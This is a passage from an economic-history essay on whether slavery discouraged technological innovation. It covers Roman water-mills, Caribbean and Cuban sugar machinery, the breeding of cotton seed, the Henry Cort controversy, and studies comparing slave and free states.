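| Water-mills | From the late Republic, in growing numbers | Less work for people and animals |
| Water-lifting wheels and screws | Roman mines, including Rio Tinto in Spain | Less bailing, but more digging at greater depth |
| Hydraulic mining, which uses rushing water to expose ore | Roman Spain and Britain | Less digging to reach the ore |

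Like the cotton gin, the mining machines could increase demand for labour. A wheel that drained a flooded gallery saved the labour of bailing, but it also opened up ore that miners could not otherwise reach. Concrete fits the theory of induced innovation in another way. Gerding notes that it made unskilled labour more important, which is what Acemoglu's theory predicts where such labour is plentiful, though the labourers on Roman building sites were largely free.

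The water-mill is the most important case, because it replaced human muscle in a job that slaves often did. Around the end of the first century BC, the poet Antipater of Thessalonica told the women who ground flour that they could now sleep late, because water nymphs were doing the work. Finley nevertheless wrote that the mill "received little application". The French historian Marc Bloch had argued in 1935 that it spread widely only after the supply of slaves dwindled.

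Archaeologists have now found mills from the first and second centuries AD, when slaves were still plentiful. At Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, an aqueduct fed sixteen water-wheels in two rows down a hillside. The site was once dated to the late Empire, but archaeologists now place it in the second century. Flohr calls Barbegal an extreme example. *Roman technology*, an encyclopaedia article, also describes a turbine mill at Chemtou in Tunisia, where water turned a horizontal wheel.

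Prices from the later Empire also suggest that water-mills could compete with slave labour on cost. In AD 301 the emperor Diocletian set maximum prices of 2,000 denarii for a water-mill and 30,000 for a male slave aged 16 to 40. At 6 percent interest, the price of one slave would have earned 1,800 denarii a year, nearly the price of the mill. The mill's price probably left out the building and the water channel, which could cost much more, and slaves may have been cheaper in earlier centuries. Even so, a miller with a good stream and enough customers had a strong reason to buy a water-mill.

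Kolb (2015), in *Epigraphy as a Source on Ancient Technology*, calls the stagnation thesis outdated, but Finley was partly right. Flohr finds that, apart from water power, new manufacturing techniques improved the quality of goods more than the quantity. Looms produced more complex patterns, but spinning and weaving did not change fundamentally, and productivity stayed low. Ploughs became a little heavier, but otherwise farmers mostly applied known methods on a larger scale.

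Technology changed least in farming and textiles, where most people worked. Slavery can explain only part of this. Finley, as Elster quotes him, did not claim that slaves did most of the farming. Slaves worked the large estates, while free peasants farmed much of the remaining land with similar tools, even though they would have kept much of the gain from better ones. A lack of savings, or of better tools to buy, explains the peasants' methods more easily than slavery does.

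Another explanation does not involve slavery. The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* summarises the historian Bret Devereaux's argument that Britain industrialised by a very specific route, through coal mines that needed pumping and a textile industry that was ready to use steam power, neither of which Rome had. This may explain why Rome had no industrial revolution, but the incentive claim is narrower. It holds that Romans would have improved their tools faster with fewer slaves, which could be true even if they never came close to building a steam engine.

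### Skilled slaves

Slavery may also have helped techniques to spread. Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and technology in pre-industrial contexts*, argues that slavery did not prevent technical progress when owners motivated slaves by reward, above all the prospect of freedom. Many slaves in Greek and Roman workshops did skilled or careful work that was hard to compel by punishment. Some had learned their trade before they were enslaved, and others afterwards. Rihll's model also includes the cost, benefits and risks of an improvement, and how easily skilled workers could move.

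The Athenian politician Aeschines described one such arrangement in 345 BC. A rich man owned nine or ten shoemakers, each of whom paid him two obols a day, while their foreman paid three. Suppose one of the shoemakers earned six obols a day and kept four. If he found a faster way to cut leather and earned eight, he would keep both extra obols and could save them to buy his freedom. That is a better deal than Smith's sharecropper had, and it largely removes the ratchet effect as long as the fee stays at two obols.

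But the owner could always raise the fee, or ask more for the slave's freedom once he saw how much the man could earn. According to Elster, Finley thought that masters generally kept their promises of freedom because slaves would otherwise have stopped working for them. Elster replied that this applies only to masters with many slaves, since a man with one or two could break his word and lose little.

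Rihll also argues that slave traders and armies carried people with different skills across borders and languages, and concentrated them in large cities and royal capitals. Rihll concludes that slavery was perhaps the main means of technology transfer in any society where free people rarely moved. Classics for All, a British charity that reviewed the book containing Rihll's chapter, adds that most innovation in the period was small-scale and that slaves would have made most of it.

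Enslaved craftsmen reached Rome in large numbers. Gerding recounts Plutarch's story that Crassus, the first-century BC politician, bought more than 500 slaves skilled in architecture and building to renovate run-down tenements. Glass-blowing reached Italy within a few decades of Rome's conquest of Syria in 64 BC, but it is hard to tell how many glass-blowers came as slaves and how many came to find customers.

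That uncertainty is the main weakness of Rihll's case. Elster notes from Finley's own work that free Greeks moved often, partly because politics in their home cities was unstable. Some skilled people would therefore have travelled anyway. Every craftsman an army carried off to Rome was also a loss to his home town, so rapid progress in the capital may have come at the expense of the provinces.

Rewards also reached only some slaves. A miner or a field hand had little chance of saving enough to buy his freedom. Improvements in mining needed aqueducts, wheels and pumps, which the state or wealthy contractors paid for. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion can encourage owner-funded improvements like these.

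Slavery could also have made Athens richer without any new techniques. Historians David Lewis and Jason Porter have studied its contribution to the city's economic growth. Athenians imported enslaved adults whose upbringing other communities had paid for, and put them to work in silver mines, mills and workshops. Adding workers in this way raises output, so the growth alone doesn't show whether techniques improved. Owners who could expand by buying more workers might still have adopted better tools.

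### Did techniques spread faster where slaves were fewer?

The surviving evidence does not show that new machines appeared later in Roman Italy than in provinces with fewer slaves, as we would expect if slavery discouraged labour-saving technology. Italy was the centre of Roman slavery, yet glass-blowing and animal-driven mills both spread there early. Concrete became common in the second century BC, while Rome's wars were bringing in huge numbers of captives. But Italy was also rich and urban, and Flohr attributes many of the innovations to demand from city consumers. Wealth could have increased both slavery and the use of new technology, hiding any harm slavery did to innovation.

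A harvesting machine from Gaul seems to fit the incentive claim better. Pliny the Elder, in the first century AD, described a toothed frame on wheels that oxen pushed through standing grain, stripping off the ears. Italian landowners, who had more slaves, do not seem to have copied it. But the agricultural writer Palladius wrote that the machine suited flat country where farmers did not need the straw. Much of Italy is hilly, and damp northern summers gave farmers more reason to harvest quickly. Slavery, terrain or weather could explain the difference.

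Comparing whole civilisations raises the same problem. Taco Terpstra's 2020 article "Roman technological progress in comparative context" compares the Roman Empire with medieval Europe and imperial China. Medieval Europe is the more awkward comparison for the claim that unfree labour weakens the incentive to innovate. Bloch thought that medieval Europeans were far ahead of the Romans in farming technology, yet many of them were serfs. The Domesday Book, a survey of England in 1086, recorded about 6,000 mills at a time when most English peasants were unfree and about one in ten of the people it counted were slaves.

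Lords had a particular reason to build mills, since they could make their tenants grind grain there and charge them for it. The mills mostly saved the labour of peasant women at home, which cost the lord nothing, so his profit came from the fee rather than from lower wages. Cheap unfree labour therefore did not stop him from adopting a machine, because his power over his tenants guaranteed him customers.

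Some techniques also spread slowly for reasons unconnected with labour. Gerding attributes the slow adoption of new building methods to weak information networks. The people who commissioned buildings were often amateurs who knew nobody who had tried the new methods, and they preferred traditional designs. Gerding suggests that new methods spread faster under the emperors, when professional contractors gained more freedom to experiment.

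A test would compare the number of slaves in each region with when each technique arrived there, and historians know neither well enough. Estimates of slaves' share of the population of Roman Italy range from about 15 to 40 percent. Egypt is the only province with many surviving census returns, which suggest that slaves made up about 11 percent of the population, but the Nile valley is so flat that few places there suited a water-mill. Wooden wheels rot, and later builders reused millstones, so a mill may have existed where archaeologists have found no trace of one. Better dating can improve the history of mills, as it did at Barbegal, but excavation is unlikely to reveal how many slaves lived nearby or what their owners paid for them.

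## Did slave plantations in the Americas innovate?

Historians of the American plantations have records that historians of Rome lack, including engine makers' order books, censuses of sugar mills and ledgers of how much cotton each enslaved person picked per day. Planters bought steam engines early and bred the best cotton seed in the world, but enslaved workers still dug fields and cut cane with hand tools.

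### Steam engines and vacuum pans

A sugar plantation was both a farm and a factory. Cut cane ferments quickly, so workers had to crush it within about a day and then boil the juice until sugar crystallised. Cattle, wind or water turned the crushing rollers. Sheridan's *Changing Sugar Technology and the Labour Nexus in the British Caribbean, 1750-1900* dates the first attempt to use steam to 1768, on the Greenwich estate in Jamaica, a year before James Watt patented his improved engine. The early engines, of the type that pumped water out of British mines, failed.

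Better engines spread quickly. Small (2021), in *Stationary Steam Engines on Sugar Plantations in the Caribbean*, reports one running on a Jamaican estate by 1800. Caribbean planters ordered 119 engines from Watt's firm between 1803 and 1825, and 148 from Fawcett of Liverpool between 1813 and 1825. Demerara, now part of Guyana, took 42 of the 79 cane-mill engines that Fawcett built from 1813 to 1817. But on Nevis, only six of about 63 sugar estates had an engine before 1840. Fawcett quoted £750 for a small engine there, about ten times the average value of an enslaved person on one Nevis estate in 1811.

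Barbados, the most intensively farmed of the sugar islands, had 506 windmills and one steam mill in 1846. The novelist Anthony Trollope, who visited in 1859–60, doubted that one planter in fifteen used steam. Slavery cannot explain the slow switch to steam, because workers there had been legally free since 1838. The trade winds were steady and cost nothing.

Among slave plantations in the Americas, Cuba's went furthest in innovating. Planters there tried steam power unsuccessfully in the 1790s and used it successfully from 1817. Curry-Machado reports in *‘Rich flames and hired tears’* that 20 percent of Cuban mills used steam in 1846 and 70 percent in 1860. Average output per mill rose from 72 tons of sugar a year in 1830 to 316 in 1860. By then Cuba was the world's leading sugar producer, and it still relied on slaves.

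Vacuum pans spread more slowly than steam. Most mills boiled juice in a "Jamaica train", a row of open kettles. A vacuum pan lowers the air pressure, so the juice boils at a lower temperature and less of the sugar burns. Only 9.4 percent of Cuba's 1,365 sugar mills, or about 128, had vacuum equipment in 1860, according to a census summarised by García Mora and Santamaría García in *Nota Bene*. A fully mechanised mill could make the same amount of sugar from 25 percent less cane, but the equipment was expensive, and planters had to borrow heavily from foreign merchants and banks.

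Cuban planters followed foreign technology closely. In 1849 Joaquín de Ayesterán installed centrifuges, which separate sugar crystals from syrup by spinning, five years after their first demonstration in Germany. But planters bought nearly all their machinery from Britain, the United States and France, and engineers often came with it. Cuba recorded 622 foreign engineers settling on the island between 1843 and 1852.

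Enslaved people also ran the machines. On the Palma estate, 11 of the 75 adult male slaves had trades, and two of them worked on the engines. A foreign engineer on another estate regularly left the slave Juan Lucumí in charge of the engine when he went away. This is strong evidence against Cairnes's claim that slaves could not do careful work. García Mora and Santamaría García attribute much of the mechanisation to the scarcity and high price of slaves, but mills with more machinery kept using slaves. Slaves' share of the sugar workforce rose from 65 percent in 1860 to 72 percent in 1877.

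Steam engines in sugar mills fit Acemoglu's theory of innovation where labour is plentiful. They mainly replaced oxen, wind and water, and let a mill crush more cane in a day. That made the people who planted and cut the cane more valuable to the owner.

### Why fieldwork stayed manual

Gangs of slaves used hoes to dig the holes for planting cane, which was some of the hardest work on the plantation. Edward Long, a Jamaican planter writing in 1774, claimed that a plough turned as much ground in a day as a hundred people with hoes, and that ploughed land gave three hogsheads of sugar an acre instead of two. Long was arguing for the plough and may have chosen favourable cases, but even a quarter of that saving in labour would have been large.

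Most planters kept the hoe. Sheridan notes that ploughing heavy clay took more oxen and horses than the pastures of the small islands could feed. Absentee owners also left their estates to hired managers, who, as the planter Bryan Edwards wrote, had "every thing to risk, and nothing to gain" from experiments.

The harvest was a bigger obstacle to labour-saving machines. If an estate needed 150 workers to cut and mill the cane but only 100 to dig holes for the next crop, a plough would replace most of the diggers, but the owner could not sell them without leaving cane to rot at harvest. Being able to sell slaves therefore gave an owner a reason to buy such machines only if they saved labour at the busiest time of year. Planters also feared what slaves might do if they had no work in the slack months.

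Nobody had a machine for the cane harvest, the busiest time of the year. Cane grows tall and tangled, and a cutter has to slice each stalk close to the ground, where it holds the most sugar, and then remove the leaves and top. Australian growers, who employed free workers, still cut most of their cane by hand in the 1950s. Slavery therefore does not explain the lack of cane-cutting machines, but it helps explain why planters ignored a plough that already existed.

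Planters adopted new plants much more readily. They quickly took up Otaheite cane, a Pacific variety that reached Jamaica in 1793. It gave a third more juice than the old cane and better fuel for the boiling house, though it exhausted the soil faster.

Jamaican inventors also concentrated on the factory. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, 28 people asked the island's Assembly for patents, mostly for improvements to milling, boiling and distilling. The records give an occupation or rank for 21 of them. Eleven were professionals or skilled tradesmen, such as millwrights and doctors, and only three were listed as planters.

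### Cotton seed and picking speed

Cotton planters in the American South also improved their plants more than their tools. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, collected records from 142 plantations covering 509 crop years, with 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. For upland cotton, the main type, the average amount a person picked in a day rose from 28 pounds in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862. This growth of 2.3 percent a year was faster than that of labour productivity in the American economy as a whole.

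Picking limited the size of the crop, because in the early nineteenth century a worker could plant and tend about twice as much cotton as they could pick. The older varieties were slow to pick because their bolls were small or their fibre clung to the pod.

In 1806 Walter Burling brought seed from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, and planters crossed the Mexican plants with local ones. The new varieties had large bolls that opened wide and ripened at about the same time, and they yielded more fibre for each pound of seed cotton. In the late 1820s Rush Nutt, a Mississippi planter, developed a variety called Petit Gulf that spread across the South. Another Mississippian, Henry Vick, had his most skilled slaves pick the finest bolls from the best plants each year, and grew their seed in isolated fields. In 1843 he bred a popular variety from a single plant.

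Breeders could not patent seed, but they could sell it at high prices while it was new. Ordinary seed sold for about 25 cents a bushel, while a variety called Banana at first sold for $100. Planters thus had a strong incentive to invent things that raised output per worker, as the theory of induced innovation predicts.

Olmstead and Rhode tested other explanations for faster picking. Larger crews picked more per person, but this advantage disappeared when they compared each plantation with itself across years. Better land in the newer western states explains part of the rise, but picking rates also more than doubled in the older south-eastern states, from 39 pounds a day in 1811 to 84 in 1862.

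The most direct evidence comes from a Louisiana plantation in 1847, where the same 58 people picked 32 percent more cotton on days when they picked a new variety called Mastodon. The comparison rests on only four of the season's 86 picking days.

Better plants accounted for only part of the growth in output per worker. In later work, Olmstead and Rhode attribute half of the growth to gains at fixed locations and half to the movement of labour between regions. Planters who sent workers west broke up many families.

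### Did violence make pickers faster?

The historian Edward Baptist gives a rival explanation in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014). Overseers weighed each person's cotton in the evening and whipped those who fell short of a quota. Pickers who beat their quota got a higher one. In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, a 2015 reply to his critics, Baptist accepts that better seed was part of the cause but calls torture the ultimate one. If he is right, planters overcame the ratchet effect by punishing people so severely that they dared not hide how fast they could pick.

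The dispute is about whether violence explains the increase in picking rates, not whether planters whipped people for picking too little. Olmstead and Rhode quote an Alabama planter who threatened in 1834 to whip women who did not pick at least 100 pounds.

Olmstead attacked Baptist's account in *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (Olmstead, Logan, Pritchett and colleagues, 2015), a set of four reviews. He pointed out that planters of Sea Island cotton, a long-fibred type grown on the coast, also had whips, yet their slaves picked little more in 1860 than in 1800. Output per slave hardly rose in rice and tobacco either. The amount an individual picked could vary by 30 percent or more from day to day, so quotas that only rose would have been unworkable. Olmstead also thought it implausible that the brutal planters of 1800 had been content with a quarter of what their successors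 demanded.

Baptist replied that Sea Island cotton is a poor comparison. Coastal planters used the task system, in which slaves could stop work once they had finished a set amount, and enslaved communities resisted any increase in that amount. Inland, people had to pick until dark. His objection is reasonable because fixed tasks could have kept coastal picking rates flat even if seed had improved. A reader replied that picking also rose on upland plantations in the older states, but that does not settle the matter because Baptist places the task system on the coast, not inland.

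The Mastodon comparison is harder for Baptist to answer because the same overseers could use the same whips on both kinds of day. Another reader noted that planters already had whips and picking books in the first decade of the century, and that Baptist had not identified which later methods of coercion would have made pickers so much faster.

Two other reviewers were more cautious about the role of violence. Trevon Logan argued that efficient organisation and brutal punishment can work together, and that people still had to pick the new varieties very fast. Jonathan Pritchett noted that the evidence on whipping is thin. Only one planter, Bennet Barrow, recorded it regularly, and historians have used his diary to argue both that whipping was rare and that it was common.

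Better seed probably explains most of the fourfold increase in pickers' productivity, while violence helps to explain why slave owners kept nearly all of the gain. Free pickers might have taken some of it as shorter days or higher pay, but enslaved pickers could not.

### Coffee and industry in Brazil

Brazil received more enslaved Africans than any other country and did not abolish slavery until 1888. Like Caribbean sugar planters, its coffee planters mechanised processing but not field work. Their slaves weeded with hoes and picked by hand, and planters often cleared new forest when the soil wore out. In the second half of the nineteenth century planters bought machines to hull the beans, and those in São Paulo invested in railways to carry coffee to the coast. The railways fit poorly with Wright's argument that slave owners had little interest in local transport. Coffee land lay far from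 the ports, so even an owner whose wealth was mostly in slaves could gain a great deal from a railway.

Factories came late to Brazil. Palma, Papadia, Pereira and Weller (2020) study the wider question in *Slavery and development in nineteenth century Brazil*. It is hard to separate slavery from the other possible reasons why factories came late. Slavery was legal in every province until 1884, so historians cannot compare slave and free provinces as Tocqueville compared Kentucky and Ohio. By the 1880s the coffee provinces of the south-east had most of the slaves, but also the railways and export income, and São Paulo later became the centre of Brazilian industry. Simply comparing provinces could therefore make slavery appear to have helped industry when coffee was responsible. Brazil also had little good coal and few schools, which could have delayed factories even without slavery.

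### Inventions by enslaved people

Benjamin Montgomery, a slave in Mississippi, designed a steamboat propeller for shallow rivers in the 1850s. Smithsonian magazine's *With Patents or Without, Black Inventors Reshaped American Industry* reports that the Patent Office rejected his application because he was a slave, then rejected his owners' application because they had not invented the propeller.

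A slave named Ned invented a cotton scraper, and his owner, Oscar Stewart, applied for a patent. In 1857 the Commissioner of Patents ruled that slaves' inventions could not be patented, and in 1858 Attorney General Jeremiah Black upheld the ban. Stewart sold the scraper anyway and made a good deal of money. He advertised it as a slave's invention and claimed this proved that slavery did not stunt the mind.

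Under the ruling, neither owners nor slaves could patent a slave's invention, which removed one reward for inventing. In 1861 the Confederacy passed a law that restored this reward to owners alone. Neither the ruling nor the law gave slaves a legal claim to profits from their inventions. Counts of southern patents therefore miss some inventions by enslaved people, just as they miss new varieties of cotton.

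Some owners offered rewards of their own. Montgomery's owner, Joseph Davis, let him run a store on the plantation, and after the Civil War Montgomery became one of the richest planters in Mississippi. His case fits Rihll's argument that slaves contributed to technical progress where owners rewarded them, but few American slaves had an owner who offered as much.

### The dispute over Henry Cort

The most ambitious recent claim about enslaved inventors came in 2023, when Jenny Bulstrode, a historian at University College London, argued that the English ironmaster Henry Cort had taken his rolling process from 76 enslaved metalworkers at John Reeder's foundry in Jamaica. The process, which Cort patented in 1783, turned scrap into bar iron by passing it, white-hot, through grooved rollers. Together with his puddling furnace, patented the next year, it helped to make Britain a leading iron producer.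 Bulstrode argued that the workers got the idea from the grooved rollers of sugar mills. She also suggested that Cort had shipped the machinery to Portsmouth after the foundry was forced to close (Taipei Times, 2023).

Jelf (2025), in *The origin of Henry Cort's iron-rolling process*, checked the sources and found no support for this claim. The documents that Bulstrode cites mention water-powered mills but no iron rollers, grooved or otherwise. Sugar rollers usually stood upright and had grooves along their length, whereas rolling iron needs grooves around the circumference. Bulstrode says Cort's relative John Cort brought news of the foundry to Portsmouth in 1781 aboard a leaking merchant ship. But newspapers recorded that ship's arrival in Lancaster, and the leaking vessel was a warship in the same convoy.

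Van Laun (2025), in *Comment to Dr Jenny Bulstrode's paper*, also found no evidence of rolling at the foundry. The editors of the journal that published Bulstrode's article declared their "unreserved support" for her claim, according to *Henry Cort and the 'Black metallurgists'*, which criticises their defence.

Jelf's argument that Reeder would never have let slaves run expensive experiments is weaker, because masters did not always know or record what their workers tried. Reeder's behaviour is better evidence. He spent years seeking compensation for the foundry, which the authorities destroyed in 1782 because they feared an invasion, and he patented a vessel for clarifying cane juice in 1786. He never claimed to have lost a new way of making iron, although Cort's patent was famous by then.

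The surviving records therefore give no good reason to credit the Jamaican workers with Cort's process, but they show that enslaved men could cast cannon and sugar boilers and forge anchors after British ironworkers had trained them. The foundry was making £4,000 a year by 1781.

### Did slavery speed up innovation in Britain?

Plantations may have encouraged innovation elsewhere even if their owners invented little machinery. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from the slave trade and Caribbean sugar helped finance British industry. More recent historians, including Baptist and Sven Beckert, give slave-grown American cotton a central role in industrialisation.

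Planters bought machinery from British engineers. As late as the 1870s, more than 90 percent of the cane mills that Puerto Rico bought came from Britain. But British engineers had built more than 2,000 steam engines for use at home by 1800, when hardly any were in use in the Caribbean. Plantation demand helped the industry grow after it was well established.

Plantations were also places to experiment. *Machines, modernity, and sugar* (2014) traces the spread of the vacuum pan and argues that manufacturers in the North later used engineering developments from tropical plantations in their designs. Ezra Dod, one of Cuba's foreign engineers, designed a juice heater and a new vacuum pan while working on sugar estates. Norbert Rillieux, a free black inventor, developed a more efficient evaporation process for sugar in the 1840s, and the Cuban census of 1860 listed his system among those in use.

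Cotton from the American South could not have prompted the invention of Britain's spinning machines, though it could have helped to spread and improve them. James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton developed the machines between about 1764 and 1779, when the South exported almost no cotton. At the time, British spinners bought their cotton from the Caribbean, Brazil and the eastern Mediterranean. Slaves grew much of it, but the quantities were small by later standards.

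Estimates of how far cotton's price fell also differ. Baptist writes that more efficient picking helped cut the real price of cotton to 25 percent of its 1800 level by 1860. Olmstead and Rhode's figures show a fall of 0.5 percent a year, which would leave the price at about 74 percent of its starting level.

Baptist also estimates that cotton accounted for almost half of American economic activity in 1836. Olmstead objects that the crop was worth about $77 million, or 5 percent of the economy. Baptist reached more than $600 million by adding the cost of inputs, which the price of cotton already includes, and sales of land and slaves, which only transfer existing property. Olmstead and Rhode argue in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018) that Baptist, Beckert and a third historian, Walter Johnson, mishandle evidence in ways that affect their main conclusions.

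Wright doubts that British mills needed slavery to get their cotton, because he thinks free family farmers might have grown as much on the same land. AIER, an American think tank, lists his 2020 article among the critiques of the claim that slave-grown cotton was indispensable. Olmstead adds that cotton output soared after emancipation. That is not a clean test of free labour, because many of the growers were sharecroppers with heavy debts and few other choices.

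Wright's doubt applies less to sugar, because free workers avoided the cane fields when they could. In Jamaica, which had spare land, annual sugar exports to Britain fell after emancipation from 65,896 tons in 1831–35 to 22,943 in 1856–60, though debt and the loss of tariff protection also contributed. In crowded Barbados, where freed people had little choice but to work for the planters, exports doubled between the early 1840s and the late 1850s. Slavery probably increased the supply of sugar, but sugar, as a food, gave British inventors far less to work on than cotton did.

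Plantations innovated most in crop breeding and processing. Cotton planters bred new varieties, and sugar planters were quick to adopt steam power and new types of cane, although they usually bought their machines from abroad. Planters did little to mechanise fieldwork, but slavery was only partly responsible, since free farmers had no practical cotton-picking machine until the 1940s. The plough is better evidence that slavery weakened the incentive to save labour, because ploughs already existed and sugar planters left them unused while they had slaves to dig.

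## Was the slave South poorer than it would have been with free labour?

Planters could breed excellent cotton and still leave the South poorer than it would have been with free labour. An economy's output, the value of what it produces in a year, depends on technique, but also on how many people work, how long they work and what land they have. Even a county of skilled farmers produced little if most of its land was uncleared. Cotton-picking rates and patents after emancipation are evidence about innovation, while land prices, wages and population are mainly evidence of how much people produced and where they wanted to live.

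Economists have recently tried to estimate slavery's effect on output by comparing counties on either side of the border between slave and free states, simulating an American economy without slavery, and counting the costs that enslaved people bore. None of these studies measured how fast techniques improved.

### Land and people along the border

Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, extended Tocqueville's comparison of Kentucky and Ohio to the whole border between slave and free states in 1860, from Delaware to Missouri. They used census data for the 142 counties that touched the border, and for wider bands of up to 300 miles on each side, to estimate how abruptly population, land prices and wages changed at the border. Their estimates allowed for gradual changes from east to west and, in the wider bands, from north to south.

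They concentrated on land because it cannot move. Free workers and investors can leave a state with bad laws, so its landowners bear much of the cost through lower land prices. A landowner in Kentucky could do anything a landowner in Ohio could, and could also use slaves. If that extra option had been the only difference, land in Kentucky should have been worth at least as much, but it was worth much less.

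| Outcome in 1860, counties within 300 miles | Slave side compared with free side |
|---|---|
| White residents | 40 fewer per 1,000 acres |
| Non-white residents | 6 more per 1,000 acres |
| Rural population density | About 40 percent lower |
| Share of land in farms | About the same |
| Share of farmland cleared or otherwise improved | 13 percentage points lower |
| Value of farms | About $11 an acre, or 43 percent, lower |
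| Wages of free workers | About 10 percent higher |

Bleakley and Rhode put the gap in farm values at 55 percent, but this is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to about 43 percent. The gap was smaller in the counties that touched the border, where soil and climate were most alike. Farms there averaged $27.68 an acre on the free side and $19.56, or 29 percent less, on the slave side.

Cincinnati probably distorted the land values that Cairnes collected in 1862, so Bleakley and Rhode repeated the comparison using only stretches of the border with no town on the free side. The gap in farm values remained. They also drew imaginary borders 50 miles north and south of the real one and found almost no jump at either. Glaciers left better soil in parts of the North, but the share of land they covered was only 8 percentage points higher on the free side of the border. Bleakley and Rhode estimate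 that this difference explains a small fraction of the gap.

### Why settlers chose the free side

A family travelling down the Ohio River in search of a farm could settle on either bank. Land was cheaper and wages were higher on the southern bank, yet most settlers chose the northern one.

Bleakley and Rhode explain this with a standard model of how people choose where to live. If the slave side had simply been less productive, both land prices and wages would have been low there. Low land prices together with high wages suggest that free people disliked living there and would come only if they earned more.

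Higher wages can explain much of the gap in land prices. Suppose a farm sells crops worth 100 and spends 56 on labour, 20 on rent and 24 on everything else. If wages rise by 10 percent, labour costs another 5.60. The farmer cannot charge more for his wheat than his neighbours do, so he can pay only 14.40 in rent, a fall of 28 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the free side's extra barns, houses and cleared fields.

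Differences in efficiency explain little. Within 150 miles of the border, farms on the slave side produced 2 to 5 percent less from the same land, labour and capital, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence against the incentive claim. But, like Fogel and Engerman's, these figures cover a single year, so they cannot show which side was improving faster.

The wage evidence is weaker for Ohio, because most of its 1860 returns are lost and Bleakley and Rhode had to use state figures from 1857 instead. But evidence on migrants supports their interpretation. Among male household heads in the border counties who were born outside the border states, 69 percent of northerners, 58 percent of immigrants and 59 percent of southerners lived on the free side. The southerners' choice is the most telling, because they knew what life in a slave state was like. But migrants often follow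 relatives, so some may have chosen the free side because earlier settlers had.

Free people had several reasons to avoid the slave side. An 1820 English guide for emigrants called Kentucky extremely fertile but unfit for English settlers, because people there looked down on white men who worked. Poor men might also have to patrol for runaways. Bleakley and Rhode estimate from surviving records that a term of patrol duty took 25 to 75 nights. In one North Carolina county, however, only about 4 percent of men served in 1810. Schools were half as dense on the slave side, but they had more teachers and money for each pupil.

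Racism also played a part. The Pennsylvania congressman David Wilmot wanted new land where white workers could avoid "the disgrace which association with negro slavery brings upon free labor". But free people of colour avoided the slave side even more than white migrants did. White settlement also fell only slightly at the northern edge of the cotton belt, where the number of slaves rose sharply. This suggests the laws and government of the slave states mattered more to white settlers than nearby plantations did, unless good cotton land attracted enough of them to mask an aversion to plantations.

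### How much of the gap was a loss?

*The Economic Effects of American Slavery* (Bleakley and Rhode 2025), a presentation of the same research, quotes Cassius Clay, a Kentucky planter who opposed slavery and said he would ask "nothing in return but the enhanced value of my land" if his state became free. Bleakley and Rhode calculate that land along the border would have gained $1,450 in value for every slave freed, nearly twice the average price of a slave in 1860, which was $778. They base this on land on the slave side being worth about $8 an acre less than on the free side, or $8,000 per 1,000 acres, with about 5.5 slaves per 1,000 acres.

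If that figure were right, the landowners of the border states could have paid for every slave's freedom and still made a profit. It is almost certainly too high, because the movement of settlers to Ohio that weakened Tocqueville's comparison affects this one too. Freeing Kentucky's slaves would have raised land prices there partly by lowering them in Ohio. Bleakley and Rhode treat the competition between the two sides as part of what they are measuring, which is reasonable for judging which system attracted more people, but not for estimating what the country as a whole lost.

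The border was also far from the cotton fields. Cotton, rice and sugar were not among the 20 main farm products within 300 miles of it, and slaves were worth most to their owners where those crops grew. Bleakley and Rhode found larger gaps when they extended their bands to 900 miles, but the Deep South had no free state to compare with Mississippi. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for Kentucky and Maryland than for the cotton states.

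### Francis's objections

The economic historian Joseph Francis repeated the border calculations in *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border* (Francis, 2024). His estimate of the gap in rural population density in 1860 was almost identical to Bleakley and Rhode's. They had reported similar results for earlier decades, but Francis found few statistically significant gaps before 1840, apart from 1790. He concluded that slavery did not hold back settlement for most of the period.

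His figures support a weaker conclusion. Within 300 miles of the border, he estimates that the slave side was more sparsely populated at every census from 1810 to 1850, as in 1860, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no gap. His estimated gap for 1800 is close to zero. The early censuses covered fewer counties, and several states changed their slavery laws during these decades, so the lack of a clear result may reflect poor data as much as the absence of an effect.

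Francis also allowed the estimated effect of slavery to vary steadily from east to west, whereas Bleakley and Rhode split the border into sections and found broadly similar effects in each. Francis found that slavery became less harmful further west and eventually had a positive effect. The turning point was on the border between Ohio and Virginia in 1800, but it moved west, and by 1860 only a few counties in far western Missouri lay beyond it. Francis reads this as a sign that slavery helped the South to settle its frontier quickly.

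That is plausible for the early years. A planter could order 50 people to clear land in a remote district, while a free family had to be persuaded to go. But a high population there does not mean that the people were well off or wanted to be there. By 1860, on Francis's own figures, slavery was associated with emptier and cheaper land along nearly the whole border.

Another objection is that abolition should have raised land prices if slavery had depressed them, but land values in the slave states fell just after emancipation. Bleakley and Rhode attribute the fall to the destruction of the war and the disruption that followed, so they prefer to compare the free and slave sides before 1861. Planters had also lost the power to force people to work their land, which would have lowered its value even without a war. Finally, settlers had been building up free Ohio for more than seventy years,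 and Mississippi could not catch up within five years of abolition.

### A simulated economy without slavery

If four million enslaved people had become free at once, their choices would have changed wages and prices everywhere, so comparing neighbouring counties cannot show the effect. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates it with a model of the whole country. The paper calculates how many free and enslaved people worked in farming, manufacturing and services in each county in 1860, and what free workers earned. In the model, free workers choose their hours, jobs and homes to suit themselves, while slaveholders make those choices for enslaved people to maximise profit. The paper then removes the slaveholders' powers one at a time.

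| Change, added to those above it | Gain to enslaved people, as a rise in their pay | Change in GDP from 1860 level |
|---|---|---|
| Owners cannot force them to work extra hours | 361% | −0.9% |
| They keep everything they earn | 731% | +6.5% |
| They choose their job and home within the South | 889% | −2.9% |
| They can move anywhere in the country | 1,192% | +9.1% |

The gain from emancipation is measured as the pay rise that would make an enslaved person as well off as if freed. Allen and colleagues value what enslaved people received, mostly food, clothing and housing, at $61 a year. A rise of 1,192 percent would take this to $788. They call this gain a lower bound because the model leaves out violence and humiliation. Free workers lose 0.7 percent because freed people compete with them for jobs in the most attractive places, and slaveholders lose their profits.

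In the third row, GDP in the model falls although people's lives improve. Owners had sent slaves to hot, malarial counties where cotton grew well. In the model, people who can choose where to live move to healthier places, where they produce less.

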